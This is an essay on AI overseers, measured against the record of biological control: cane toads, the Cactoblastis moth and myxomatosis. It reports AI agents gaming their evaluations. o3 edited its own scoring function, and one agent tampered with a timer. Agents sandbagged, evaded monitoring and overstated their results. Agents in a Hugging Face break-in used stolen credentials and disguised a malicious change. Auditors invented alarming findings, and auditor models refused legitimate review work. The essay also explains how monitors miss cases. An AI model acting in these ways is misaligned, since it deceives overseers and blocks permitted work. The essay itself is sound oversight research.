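The toads now advance westward by an estimated 40 to 60 km a year. Their spread was slow at first, and Downie (2023) cites research showing that they evolved to disperse faster as they advanced. One mechanism is spatial sorting, in which the toads that travel furthest in each generation end up together at the front, where they can breed only with each other, and their young tend to be fast too. This process favours fast toads regardless of how many beetles they eat. By analogy, the open-source overseer that spreads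 furthest may be the one that is easiest to install, whether or not it is good at catching misbehaviour.

Native predators also changed. Some fish, frogs and small marsupials learn to leave toads alone after one unpleasant meal. Red-bellied black snakes learn slowly, but the few that survived the toads' arrival tended to carry genes for avoiding toads or resisting the poison, which they passed on. Cane Toads in Oz reports that northern quolls, cat-sized marsupial predators, are recovering in Queensland and have an inherited tendency not to eat toads. But yellow-spotted monitors showed no sign of recovery at most of the sites that Pettit and colleagues surveyed, even where toads had been present for up to 80 years.

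Conservationists have tried to speed up the learning. A small toad makes a monitor ill without killing it, so a monitor that eats one may avoid the deadly adults later. *Teacher toads* (Ward-Fear, Bunuba Rangers and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the method across a remote part of the Kimberley region, which followed a first test on quolls and a small trial with monitors. Scientific American reports that the team chose seven areas that toads were about to reach and released some 200,000 eggs, tadpoles and young toads at three of them. Monitor numbers fell by up to 94% at the untreated sites. At the treated sites they ended at between 35% and 140% of their earlier level, according to a summary in Natural Habitat Adventures' *Animal academics interspecies teachers*. The method worked, but one treated site still lost about two thirds of its monitors.

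In the crocodile trial, researchers removed the poisonous parts of dead toads, injected the carcasses with a chemical that causes nausea, and hung 2,395 of these baits over pools in four gorge systems. Crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first night and 51% on the fifth, when they were still taking chicken significantly more often.

At Danggu Geikie Gorge, toads had killed about 30% of the crocodiles in each of the two years before baiting. After the baiting in 2021, only three more died that season (1.5%), which is the basis of the reported 95% fall in deaths. That figure overstates the effect of the baits, because it compares the end of one dry season with whole seasons. Twelve crocodiles died in all of 2021 (about 6%), and 21 died in 2022 (11%). Those rates are still well below the 40% and 36% at the one unbaited site, although that site held only about 20 crocodiles.

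These rescue efforts reduce the damage in chosen places, but they need repeating as animals forget or newcomers arrive. Testing the toad before its release in 1935 would have cost much less.

### A moth that was safe in one country

Australia's enthusiasm for the toad came partly from an earlier success. By the mid-1920s prickly pear, a cactus from the Americas, had overrun roughly 24 million hectares of Queensland and New South Wales, an area about the size of the United Kingdom. In 1926 scientists began releasing *Cactoblastis cactorum*, an Argentinian moth whose caterpillars tunnel through the cactus's pads. Within about seven years the caterpillars had destroyed most of the prickly pear.

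*Cactoblastis* is a specialist, and Australia has no native cacti, so the moth had almost nothing else to attack. Its success was therefore poor evidence about the toad, which eats nearly anything it can swallow.

In 1957 people released the same moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis to control native prickly pears that had become weeds in pasture. The moth spread through the region and by 1989 had reached Florida, either on its own or in shipments of ornamental cacti. There it attacks native prickly pears and threatens the already extremely rare semaphore cactus. Mexico has dozens of native prickly pear species, and farmers there grow the plant for food. The Mexican government had to eradicate outbreaks of the moth on two islands off the Yucatán coast.

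The moth ate prickly pear in Florida as it had in Queensland, so none of this required it to evolve a new diet. Host specificity describes how narrowly a control agent confines itself to its intended target, but whether its diet is safe depends on what else lives where people release it.

### How host-specificity testing works

Modern testing takes the place of release into account from the start. Procedures vary by country and by type of agent, but for an insect that attacks a weed they run roughly as follows:

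1. **Choosing test species.** Researchers begin with the weed's closest relatives in the region and work outward through its genus and family to more distant plants. The entomologist Anthony Wapshere set out this approach in 1974. They add important crops and threatened species.
2. **Feeding trials.** In a no-choice trial, researchers cage the insect with one test plant, so that it must eat the plant or starve. They record whether it feeds, lays eggs and produces young that reach adulthood. Plants that pass as food go on to choice trials, in which the weed is also available, and sometimes to open-field trials in the insect's home country.
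3. **Risk assessment.** The researchers estimate whether the insect would meet each vulnerable plant in the wild and how much damage it would do. They weigh this against the damage from the weed and from the alternatives, such as herbicide.
4. **Permission.** A government regulator reviews the evidence, usually with advice from outside specialists, and decides whether to allow the release.
5. **Follow-up.** Researchers return to the release sites to check the weed and its vulnerable neighbours, and compare what they find with the predictions.

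No-choice feeding trials can overstate the risk from an agent, because a starving insect may eat a plant that it would ignore in the wild. In choice trials, the insect may ignore a plant that it would eat once successful control had made the weed scarce, so these trials can understate the risk.

How closely a native plant is related to the target weed is a good guide to its risk from a biological control agent. Robert Pemberton, in *Predictable risk to native plants in weed biological control* (2000), reviewed 117 agents that had become established in the United States and the Caribbean. Fifteen of the insects used native plants, and only one of the 117 agents used a native plant unrelated to its target weed.

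Feeding trials would have shown that the cane toad eats many kinds of prey, which would be enough for a regulator to reject it today. They would not have revealed its poison, because most of the animals it killed died from eating it. A test that covers only what an agent attacks can miss harm the agent causes in other ways.

### How typical the toad is

Most introductions have much less effect than the toad, and many have none. Cock and colleagues updated the BIOCAT database in *Trends in the classical biological control of insect pests by insects* (2016) and counted 6,158 introductions of insects to control insect pests up to 2010. About 33% led to an established population, and about 10% achieved satisfactory control. People often tried several natural enemies against the same pest, and they brought 172 of the 588 target species, or 29%, under satisfactory control.

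Serious harm also appears to be rare, at least among agents used against weeds. Suckling and Sforza, in *What magnitude are observed non-target impacts from weed biocontrol?* (2014), found that more than 99% of 512 agents had caused no known significant harm to other plants. Where agents did attack other plants, more than 90% of the effects were minimal or minor. The largest effects came from *Cactoblastis* and from a weevil that attacks native North American thistles.

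Minor attacks on other species are more common. Hawkins and Marino reported in 1997 that 16% of 313 parasitic insect species introduced to North America were known to attack native insects. These attacks may not reduce native populations, but researchers have rarely checked. The absence of known harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety when nobody has looked for harm, and it can take decades for anyone to look. The cane toad's effects went unsurveyed for forty years.

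None of these databases includes the toad, which is neither an insect nor a weed agent. It belongs with the mongoose and other vertebrates that people released despite their broad diets, a group with a much worse record.

Designers cannot apply these rates directly to AI overseers. About two thirds of the insect introductions in BIOCAT failed to establish, which presumably prevented some harm. The environment does not screen out poor AI overseers in this way. A poor overseer starts acting as soon as an administrator turns it on and continues until somebody notices a problem.

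### Questions to ask about an overseer

The parallels below are inferences from biology and are most useful as a list of things to test. A designer can start with the overseer's permissions, which determine what it can act on besides its intended targets. For example, an overseer that can quarantine any program on a hospital's network can quarantine the appointment system as well as an intruder.

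Testers could choose cases for an AI monitor as biologists do in host testing, by starting with the closest relatives of the target. For a monitor that should stop agents from deleting data without permission, these are deletions that the user requested, followed by routine clean-up of temporary files. For guardrails against cyberattacks, they include a victim's analysis of the attack, as in the Hugging Face case. Testers should also include rare but critical work, such as an emergency repair, for the same reason that biologists include threatened plants. They need to measure how often AI auditors raise false alarms on such cases.

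The cane toad's history suggests two less obvious checks. The first is whether a new overseer displaces safeguards that already work, as the toad probably did by killing animals that were controlling the beetles. A company that replaces its human reviewers with a monitor should compare the whole new arrangement with the whole old one, because a count of the monitor's catches omits problems that only the reviewers would have found. The second check is what happens when something acts on the overseer, since the toad did most of its damage to animals that attacked it. For example, an attacker who takes over an overseer with broad permissions gains all of those permissions.

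The *Cactoblastis* moth shows why the location of tests matters. An overseer that works well in its developer's own codebase may block ordinary work at a bank, where the same command has a different purpose. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier also improved most when it was given information about the local environment. An operator can first run a new overseer in log-only mode on local traffic and review what it would have blocked. The operator should repeat this after giving the overseer new permissions or moving it to a new department, just as the moth needed a new assessment before anyone took it to the Caribbean.

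A hosted overseer is far easier to recall than cane toads or every copy of an open-source overseer. But switching an overseer off does not restore a file it deleted or undo a bad patch that other software now depends on. Until local tests are complete, it is safer to let the overseer pause an action or ask a person, but not do anything irreversible.

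## Estimating the false alarms and side effects of AI overseers

An AI overseer's effects on bystanders should be easier to survey than the cane toad's were, because an overseer can leave a record every time it flags or blocks something. People can check a sample of these records to estimate how often the overseer was wrong. False alarms, or reports of misbehaviour where there was none, are therefore the non-target harm that designers can most easily measure.

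Other side effects are harder to count. Safety measures can stop people from doing legitimate work, and a hasty response can cause damage even when the alert is correct.

### Testing AI auditors on labelled logs

To measure false alarms, testers need logs they already know are harmless. METR (2025) built a suitable dataset, MALT, from 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. Its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 by hand and found 1,014 harmless. Most of the others contained either reward hacking or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, for example to hide a dangerous skill.

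METR then asked language models to read the transcripts and give each a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Raising the score needed for an alert reduces false alarms but lets more misbehaviour through. METR estimated that its researchers could handle false alarms on about 5% of harmless runs during a typical evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

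Hall and Thompson reran these tests in October 2026 with nearly the same prompt, using two of METR's original models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary by OpenTools, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and gives a range of 71–81% for sandbagging.

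Some of the reward hacking was easy to recognise. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass, and every auditor flagged the run. But monitors also miss obvious cases. In METR's original tests, a monitor gave a score of 0 to a run in which the agent had tampered with the clock that timed its code.

The 98% figure is less certain than it looks because MALT contains only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so the gap between 87% and 98% is about eleven runs. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, so a newer model cannot explain the improvement.

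The evidence on sandbagging is weaker still, because METR searched its records and found no severe natural cases. It instead told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the agent's reasoning. METR warns that these staged examples are often obvious, whereas real sandbagging might look exactly like the work of a less capable model. Detection also got worse when the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning. The 80% detection rate therefore applies to staged sandbagging by agents whose reasoning is visible to the monitor.

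### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 logs, of which 1% contain misbehaviour. Its overseer catches 98% of the bad logs and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag 980 of the 1,000 bad logs and 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only about a third of its alerts will be real. If just 0.1% of the logs are bad, the same overseer will raise 98 real alerts and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than one alert in twenty will be real.

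The share of alerts that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of logs that are bad, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table gives results for 100,000 logs and a detection rate of 98%.

| Share of logs that are bad | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1,960 | 1,960 | 50% |
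| 1% | 2% | 980 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 98 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

As a rule of thumb, about half of a good overseer's alerts are real when its false-alarm rate equals the share of logs that are bad. If 0.1% of logs are bad, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, which is one-fiftieth of the rate in the MALT tests.

Test results can hide this problem because testers collect as much misbehaviour as they can. MALT has 1,505 staged sandbagging runs and 1,014 harmless runs that people have reviewed. With 78% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor would raise about 1,170 correct alerts and 51 false ones on these runs, so 96% of its alerts would be correct. METR cautions that the mix of labels in MALT does not show how common misbehaviour is.

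*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary coding work. Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in around 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. Others falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

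The rate of cheating may already be falling. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. As cheating becomes rarer, a larger share of an unchanged overseer's alerts will be false.

OpenTools reports that Hall and Thompson's auditors would raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The ratio depends on how common misbehaviour is. An overseer that catches 98% of bad logs and wrongly flags 3% of good ones would produce this ratio if 2% of logs were bad. If 0.1% were bad, the same overseer would raise about 31 false alarms per catch.

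False alarms burden reviewers first. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual setup at AI companies, in which monitors flag suspicious transcripts and people then judge whether the activity is concerning and choose a response. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check and the overseer has a 2% false-alarm rate, reviewers spend 45 minutes per real case when 1% of logs are bad. When 0.1% of logs are bad, they spend more than five hours per real case.

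### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case of misbehaviour but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. For such an estimate, an analyst needs to know only how many false alerts to expect, not which alerts are false. If the overseer flags a share *a* of logs, the share of all logs that are bad is (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). In the first example, the overseer flags 2.96% of logs, and the formula correctly gives 1%.

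However, when misbehaviour is rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the analyst assumed 2% but the true rate were 2.5%, the formula would still give 1%, when the correct answer would be about 0.5%. Comparisons between two versions of an agent are more reliable, as long as the overseer makes mistakes at the same rate on both. This is worth checking because a new version may write or work differently enough to change the false-alarm rate.

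Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. If an overseer raises no false alarms on *n* harmless logs, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Zero false alarms on MALT's 1,014 reviewed harmless runs would therefore show only that the rate is below 0.3%, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such runs. MALT has another 8,229 runs that METR presumes to be harmless, but METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so some apparent false alarms on these runs would be correct detections.

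Missed cases are harder to find than false alarms. In the example with 1% bad logs, the overseer misses 20 bad logs among the 97,040 it does not flag. A person reading unflagged logs at random would find about one bad log in every 4,850. An operator who only follows up alerts will therefore learn a lot about false alarms but almost nothing about misses.

### How training can create false alarms

Developers can train an auditor to be more accurate, but a poorly chosen reward can increase false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models, some of which had hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. They first tried rewarding the auditor for how concerning its findings were, and then for finding the planted behaviour. Under both rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings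 or state conclusions it had not established.

Rosu and Wang had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. They also had to include models with nothing planted in them, which made up half of the training cases in the best version. The auditor from that version matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure, and its score for avoiding false positives stayed above 99%.

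Tuning an overseer only on users' complaints tends to make it too lenient, while Rosu and Wang's early attempts were too strict. Developers who reward an overseer for its catches should also test it on harmless cases and penalise it for flagging them. The auditor's 99% score comes from cases like those it was trained on, so an operator would still need to measure its false alarms on their own work.

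### An investigation that relied on AI auditors

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a review of logs that nobody had labelled in advance. The three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI's offices to work through the agents' transcripts and the more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI gave them $400,000 of API credits, or about $300 per transcript.

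METR describes several errors by its AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR expects that it missed other errors. Checking was difficult because the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and often did not highlight the most important findings.

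Some of the errors made the agents under investigation look better than they were. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another analyst to review the case, and that analyst suggested that the original account might have been too harsh because other agents had approved the change. Adding a reviewer evidently helps little if it has the same weaknesses as the analyst it checks.

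METR also could not rule out that its analysts were lying, although it noticed no specific instance. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly investigating its own conduct.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says that an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. The case gives no false-alarm rate because nobody knows the right answer for most of the transcripts. But it shows that auditors can be too lenient as well as too suspicious, so few alerts are not enough to show that an auditor is accurate.

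### Refusals and blocks that stop legitimate work

Over-refusal occurs when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Hall and Thompson encountered this when they tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors and both models refused to label any of the logs. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept the original to compare their results with METR's.

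An overseer that refuses to read a log has neither flagged nor cleared it. If the software around the overseer treats a refusal as "no alert", the logs that look most dangerous may go unread. An operator should therefore count refusals separately and send the refused logs to another reviewer.

OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block suspicious security work, similarly hindered METR's investigation until OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol without them. METR calls this access crucial. Hugging Face had also run into guardrails when it tried to analyse the same break-in. The safeguards probably obstructed both organisations because responding to the attack involved the same code and commands as the attack. METR could ask OpenAI for an exemption, but a small company dealing with an intrusion at night may have nobody to ask.

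These incidents show that over-blocking happens and can matter, but not how often it happens. A developer can measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. The developer should report this rate separately from the rate on everyday work, because a safeguard that blocks very little overall may still block most of what a security team does.

Overseers that check every action also have more chances to make mistakes. If an overseer wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless actions and an agent takes 200 actions in a session, about 63% of sessions will include at least one wrongful block, assuming the errors are independent. Users may find even a low error rate per action unacceptable if it keeps interrupting their work.

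### Damage from correct findings

An automated defender can also cause harm when it is right. If it finds a real flaw in software, fixing the flaw may break something else.

This became a public issue in November 2026, after a series of technology failures in the United States. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) relays a list compiled by Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter. The list includes a Microsoft outage on November 12, a nationwide halt to flights on November 13, disruption at major banks on November 16, and the failure of the National Security Agency's classified internal network on November 17.

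Officials have attributed only the NSA outage to patching. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the director of national intelligence and several other sources blamed the patching of flaws in the programming language PHP. The evidence about the banks is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found, but McAfee traces this claim to a Washington Sun story with three anonymous sources.

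The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI. *This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying the country was "not under systemic attack". So it would be wrong to treat all four failures as side effects of AI.

But the pressure behind the NSA outage affects other organisations too. Perlroth says AI has tripled the pace at which new flaws are discovered compared with last year. Many organisations cannot keep up with that many repairs. Geller (2026), in *What the hell is going on?*, expects businesses to struggle with ageing systems that were not designed for current threats. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports warnings from former security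 officials that rushed fixes can increase the risk of downtime.

Waiting is also dangerous. Perlroth puts the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which implies that attackers often use a flaw before a fix is available. If so, a day of testing extends an exposure that has already lasted a week. The extra day may be acceptable for a flaw that is hard to reach, but probably not for one that attackers are using to steal data.

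Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, expects more outages but considers the work necessary. He may well be right, but it is hard to check whether the benefits outweigh the disruption, because outages are visible while most of the attacks that patches prevent are not. An organisation can at least limit outages by installing each patch on a few machines first and keeping a way to reverse it. It should also compare the number of flaws its defender reports with the number of fixes its engineers can test. If the defender finds 300 flaws a month and the engineers can safely fix 100, ranking the flaws by danger will help more than finding another 50.

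### When false alarms are worth their cost

False alarms are worth paying for if the misbehaviour the overseer catches would have cost more than they do. In the example with 0.1% bad logs, the overseer raises about 20 false alarms for each real catch. If each alert costs $50 to check, each catch costs about $1,070. This is cheap if the catch prevents an agent from deleting a customer database, but expensive if it only corrects an overstated progress report.

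Biologists accept some false alarms for a similar reason. No-choice feeding trials can lead a regulator to reject a safe insect, but the regulator can reconsider a rejection and can't reverse a release. By analogy, false alarms from an AI overseer are more acceptable when they concern irreversible actions, especially if a person can clear the alarms quickly.

The cyber classifiers in the Hugging Face case illustrate both the benefits and the side effects of AI oversight. OpenAI had turned them off for the evaluation in which the attack began, and METR thinks it likely that they would have blocked many of the attackers' actions. The same classifiers later obstructed METR until OpenAI granted an exemption. Disrupting a break-in that lasted several days would have been well worth a delay of that kind.

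Too many false alarms also cause people to stop paying attention. In Anthropic's study, testers became much less likely to refuse dangerous commands after fifty or more requests. If tired reviewers dismiss half of the real alerts they see, an overseer that detects 98% of real problems leads to action on only 49% of them. Operators may also make an overseer less strict if it interrupts them too often.

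The average number of false alarms per catch can make a sensitive setting look better than it is. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of bad logs with a 2% false-alarm rate, and a more sensitive setting would catch 98% with a 5% rate. If 1,000 of 100,000 logs are bad, the sensitive setting produces about five false alarms per catch, but switching to it adds 2,970 false alarms for only 80 more catches, or about 37 for each additional catch. A hospital might accept that to protect patients' records if it has enough staff to check nearly 6,000 alerts.

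## Setting how severely an overseer acts: the myxomatosis record

A designer who knows how much harm false alarms do still has to decide how readily an overseer should act, and whether it should then raise an alert, pause the agent or shut it down. These settings may not last, because people who find the overseer too strict can loosen it, and its early test results then no longer describe how it behaves. The myxoma virus also changed in severity after Australians released it in 1950 to control rabbits, and biologists have followed it for more than seventy years.

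### A virus that killed too quickly

European rabbits spread across Australia after settlers released a small group of wild ones in 1859, and by 1950 there were probably hundreds of millions. The myxoma virus comes from South America, where it gives a local forest rabbit a harmless skin tumour. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, a disease that swells the head and eyelids, suppresses the immune system and usually kills.

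The release nearly failed. Researchers had run earlier field trials in very dry country, where there were no mosquitoes to carry the virus (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015, *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*). Between March and November 1950, scientists infected rabbits at five sites in the wetter Murray Valley, and the virus again seemed to die out. It reappeared in December. Floods had let mosquitoes breed in normally dry country, and within one summer the disease crossed much of south-eastern Australia. Some places lost 99–100% of their rabbits. Nobody could count the dead, but field workers guessed that there were tens of millions.

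The released strain killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, usually within 10 to 12 days. Slightly milder strains, which still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits, displaced it within about two years. Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, note that this happened while people were still releasing the more virulent virus.

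The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues tracked the change by injecting laboratory rabbits, usually in groups of five or six, with virus from the field. They sorted the strains into grades of virulence, the harm a pathogen does to its host. Later researchers split grade 3 in two.

| Grade | Share of infected laboratory rabbits killed | Average survival time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | up to 13 days |
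| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3A | 90–95% | 17–22 days |
| 3B | 70–90% | 23–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | under 50% | not defined |

Survival time matters in this scheme because six rabbits are too few to estimate a strain's death rate precisely. A strain that kills 90% of rabbits has a 53% chance of killing all six in a test, which would make it look like grade 1 if only deaths were counted. But the rabbits would still take longer to die than those infected with a grade 1 strain.

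Grade 1 strains soon became rare in the wild. In samples collected from 1952 to 1981, grade 3 was the most common, with smaller numbers of grade 4. Virulence had therefore stopped falling while the common strains still killed most of the laboratory rabbits they infected.

### Why slightly milder strains spread

Mosquitoes carry the myxoma virus on their mouthparts, and it does not multiply inside them. *Epidemiological consequences of the mechanical transmission of myxomatosis by mosquitoes* (Fenner, Day and Woodroofe, 1956) compared the two strains that had started the Australian and European epidemics with three milder ones from the field. All five produced about the same amount of virus in the rabbits' skin, and mosquitoes passed them on about equally well. The milder strains had an advantage because a rabbit that lives for three weeks with infectious sores can infect more mosquitoes than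 one that dies in eleven days.

Strains that were too mild also spread badly. The team found that neuromyxoma, a grade 5 laboratory variant, multiplied poorly in the skin and that mosquitoes very rarely transmitted it. Neuromyxoma may be an extreme case, but rabbits' immune systems control other grade 5 strains fairly quickly too.

The team also passed the original strain through nine rounds of rabbits and mosquitoes, and it remained as deadly as before, so mosquito transmission alone was not enough to make it milder. Each round gave the virus only one week in the rabbit, which meant that a variant that kept its host alive into a third week had no advantage. The experimenters did not set out to test why the virus grew milder in the wild, but the result fits the idea that it did so because longer infections spread further there.

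The rabbit flea was the main carrier in Britain. Mead-Briggs and Vaughan (1975), in *The differential transmissibility of myxoma virus strains of differing virulence grades*, combed fleas from infected wild rabbits and tested how many could pass on the disease. Few could do so before the rabbit had been ill for 10 to 12 days, whatever the strain. Rabbits with grade 1 strains died within 10 to 15 days, and on average 12% of their fleas were infective. The average was 8% for rabbits that recovered and 42% for those that died between 17 and 44 days after infection.

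The virus therefore spread best from rabbits that stayed ill for weeks before dying. It became milder only to the extent that this helped it spread.

In laboratory rabbits, mosquitoes transmitted grade 4 strains best, but grade 3 strains were more common in the wild. Kerr and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that wild rabbits were changing as well.

### Resistance at Lake Urana

The best evidence that rabbits changed comes from Lake Urana in New South Wales, where almost every rabbit caught myxomatosis each summer. Marshall and Fenner (1958), in *Studies in the epidemiology of infectious myxomatosis of rabbits*, collected young rabbits between epidemics, raised them to four months and excluded those that were already immune. They then injected the rest with KM13, a grade 3 strain that killed about 90% of laboratory rabbits. They chose this strain because the original virus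 would have killed nearly all the animals and hidden small differences between them. Marshall and Douglas (1961) extended the tests in a later part of the same series.

| Rabbits tested | Earlier epidemics | Number tested | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory rabbits | 0 | 93 | 89% |
| Lake Urana, 1953 | 2 | 41 | 88% |
| Lake Urana, 1954 | 3 | 116 | 80% |
| Lake Urana, 1955 | 4 | 31 | 45% |
| Lake Urana, 1956 | 5 | 35 | 54% |
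| Lake Urana, 1958 | 7 | 142 | 26% |

The death rate fell from about 90% to 26% over seven epidemics, or roughly seven generations of rabbits. The steepest drop came after November 1954, when researchers released a highly lethal French strain at the lake and far fewer rabbits survived the summer. The harsher virus may have selected more strongly for resistance, but groups of 31 and 35 rabbits are too small to establish when resistance rose.

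The 26% also applies only to KM13. Marshall and Douglas injected wild rabbits from two districts of Victoria with the original 1950 strain, and it killed 37 of 43 in one group and 18 of 20 in the other, compared with 99.8% of unselected rabbits. Resistance protected rabbits much better against a moderately severe virus than against the most severe one. Resistant rabbits still caught the virus but controlled it better.

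A deadlier agent does not always produce resistance faster. In 1971 the geneticist J. M. Rendel argued that if a disease kills nearly every animal it infects, most of the next generation's parents will be animals that never caught it, resistant or not. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) tracks resistance across 37 Australian trials from 1950 to 1995. Resistance rose quickly for ten years, levelled off for ten to fifteen, and rose again after Australians introduced rabbit fleas to spread the virus. The second rise was slower than the first, as Rendel would have expected, since myxomatosis kills a larger share of young rabbits when fleas carry it.

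### The trade-off between severity and spread

Many biologists used to think that a parasite and its host would end up living together with little harm to either. Kerr and colleagues cite a 1983 objection by the theorists Robert May and Roy Anderson. They argued that this outcome should be expected only if virulence doesn't affect how well the parasite spreads or how long the host stays infectious, and in the myxoma virus it affects both.

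Anderson and May's model compares strains by *R*₀, the number of new infections that one infected animal causes when every other animal is susceptible. An infected rabbit passes the virus on at a rate *b*, which may depend on the strain's virulence. It dies of the infection at a rate *a*, and it recovers or dies of something else at a rate *m*. The infection therefore lasts 1/(*m* + *a*) days on average, and multiplying that by the rate of transmission gives

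*R*₀ = *b*(*a*) / (*m* + *a*).

The strain with the highest *R*₀ should eventually displace the others. Which strain that is depends on how transmission changes with virulence:

- If *b* is constant, a deadlier strain shortens the infection and gets nothing in return. *R*₀ is highest when *a* is zero, so the mildest strain wins.
- If *b* is proportional to *a*, so that *b* = *ka*, then *R*₀ = *ka* / (*m* + *a*). This always rises with *a*, so the severest strain wins.
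- If *b* is proportional to the square root of *a*, extra virulence helps transmission but helps less and less. The slope of *R*₀ is then *k*(*m* − *a*) / (2√*a*(*m* + *a*)²), which is positive when *a* is below *m* and negative when it is above. The best strain has *a* = *m*.

In the third case, a strain with an intermediate death rate wins, as happened in Australia. Suppose *m* is 0.04 a day, so that a rabbit the virus did not kill would stay infectious for 25 days on average. The winning strain then has a death rate of 0.04 a day. If rabbits become resistant and recover sooner, so that *m* rises to 0.07, the winning strain's death rate also rises to 0.07. The table shows *R*₀ for four strains, with *k* set to 1.

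| Death rate from infection, per day | *R*₀ when *m* = 0.04 | *R*₀ when *m* = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| 0.04 | 2.50 | 1.82 |
| 0.07 | 2.41 | 1.89 |
| 0.4 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

Resistance in rabbits reduces the spread of every strain, especially the mild ones. The mildest strain in the table would spread among the original rabbits but die out among the resistant ones, because its *R*₀ falls below 1. The strain that did best among the original rabbits falls behind by only about 4%, so the model predicts a slow return to higher virulence. Because resistant rabbits survive any given strain better, a strain has to be deadlier in laboratory rabbits to be equally deadly in the wild, which shifts the measured grades toward higher virulence too.

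The square-root curve is a convenient assumption that nobody measured. It implies that half of infected rabbits die at the level of virulence that spreads best, whereas a cube root would imply a third. The model also treats *m* as the same for every strain, although rabbits clear very mild strains sooner. It predicts that a single strain will prevail, but several grades of the virus have persisted together, perhaps because rabbits' resistance and living conditions vary from place to place.

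### The return of highly lethal strains

Ross and Sanders recall in *Changes in the virulence of myxoma virus strains in Britain* (1987) that Fenner and a colleague predicted in 1965 that more virulent strains would spread better among resistant rabbits. Europe provided a second test of both parts of this account.

In June 1952 a landowner in north-western France infected two wild rabbits with a different strain of the myxoma virus, about as deadly as the Australian one. It spread across western Europe despite strenuous efforts to stop it and reached Britain in 1953, where it killed an estimated 99% of wild rabbits. Milder strains appeared there within about a year, and by 1962, 64% of 222 British samples were grade 3. The climate, main carrier and starting strain all differed from Australia's, so the first round of attenuation evidently did not depend on circumstances particular to Australia.

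Resistance came later in Britain. It was slight in 1966, but by 1976 nearly 80% of rabbits from the same place survived a grade 3 strain. The virus then became more severe. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2017) reports that over 90% of the strains tested in 1981 were grade 2 or 3A. The eight British viruses from 2008 to 2013 that the team tested ranged from grade 1 to grade 5. One killed laboratory rabbits in 9.1 days on average, compared with 12.5 days for the strain that had started the European epidemic.

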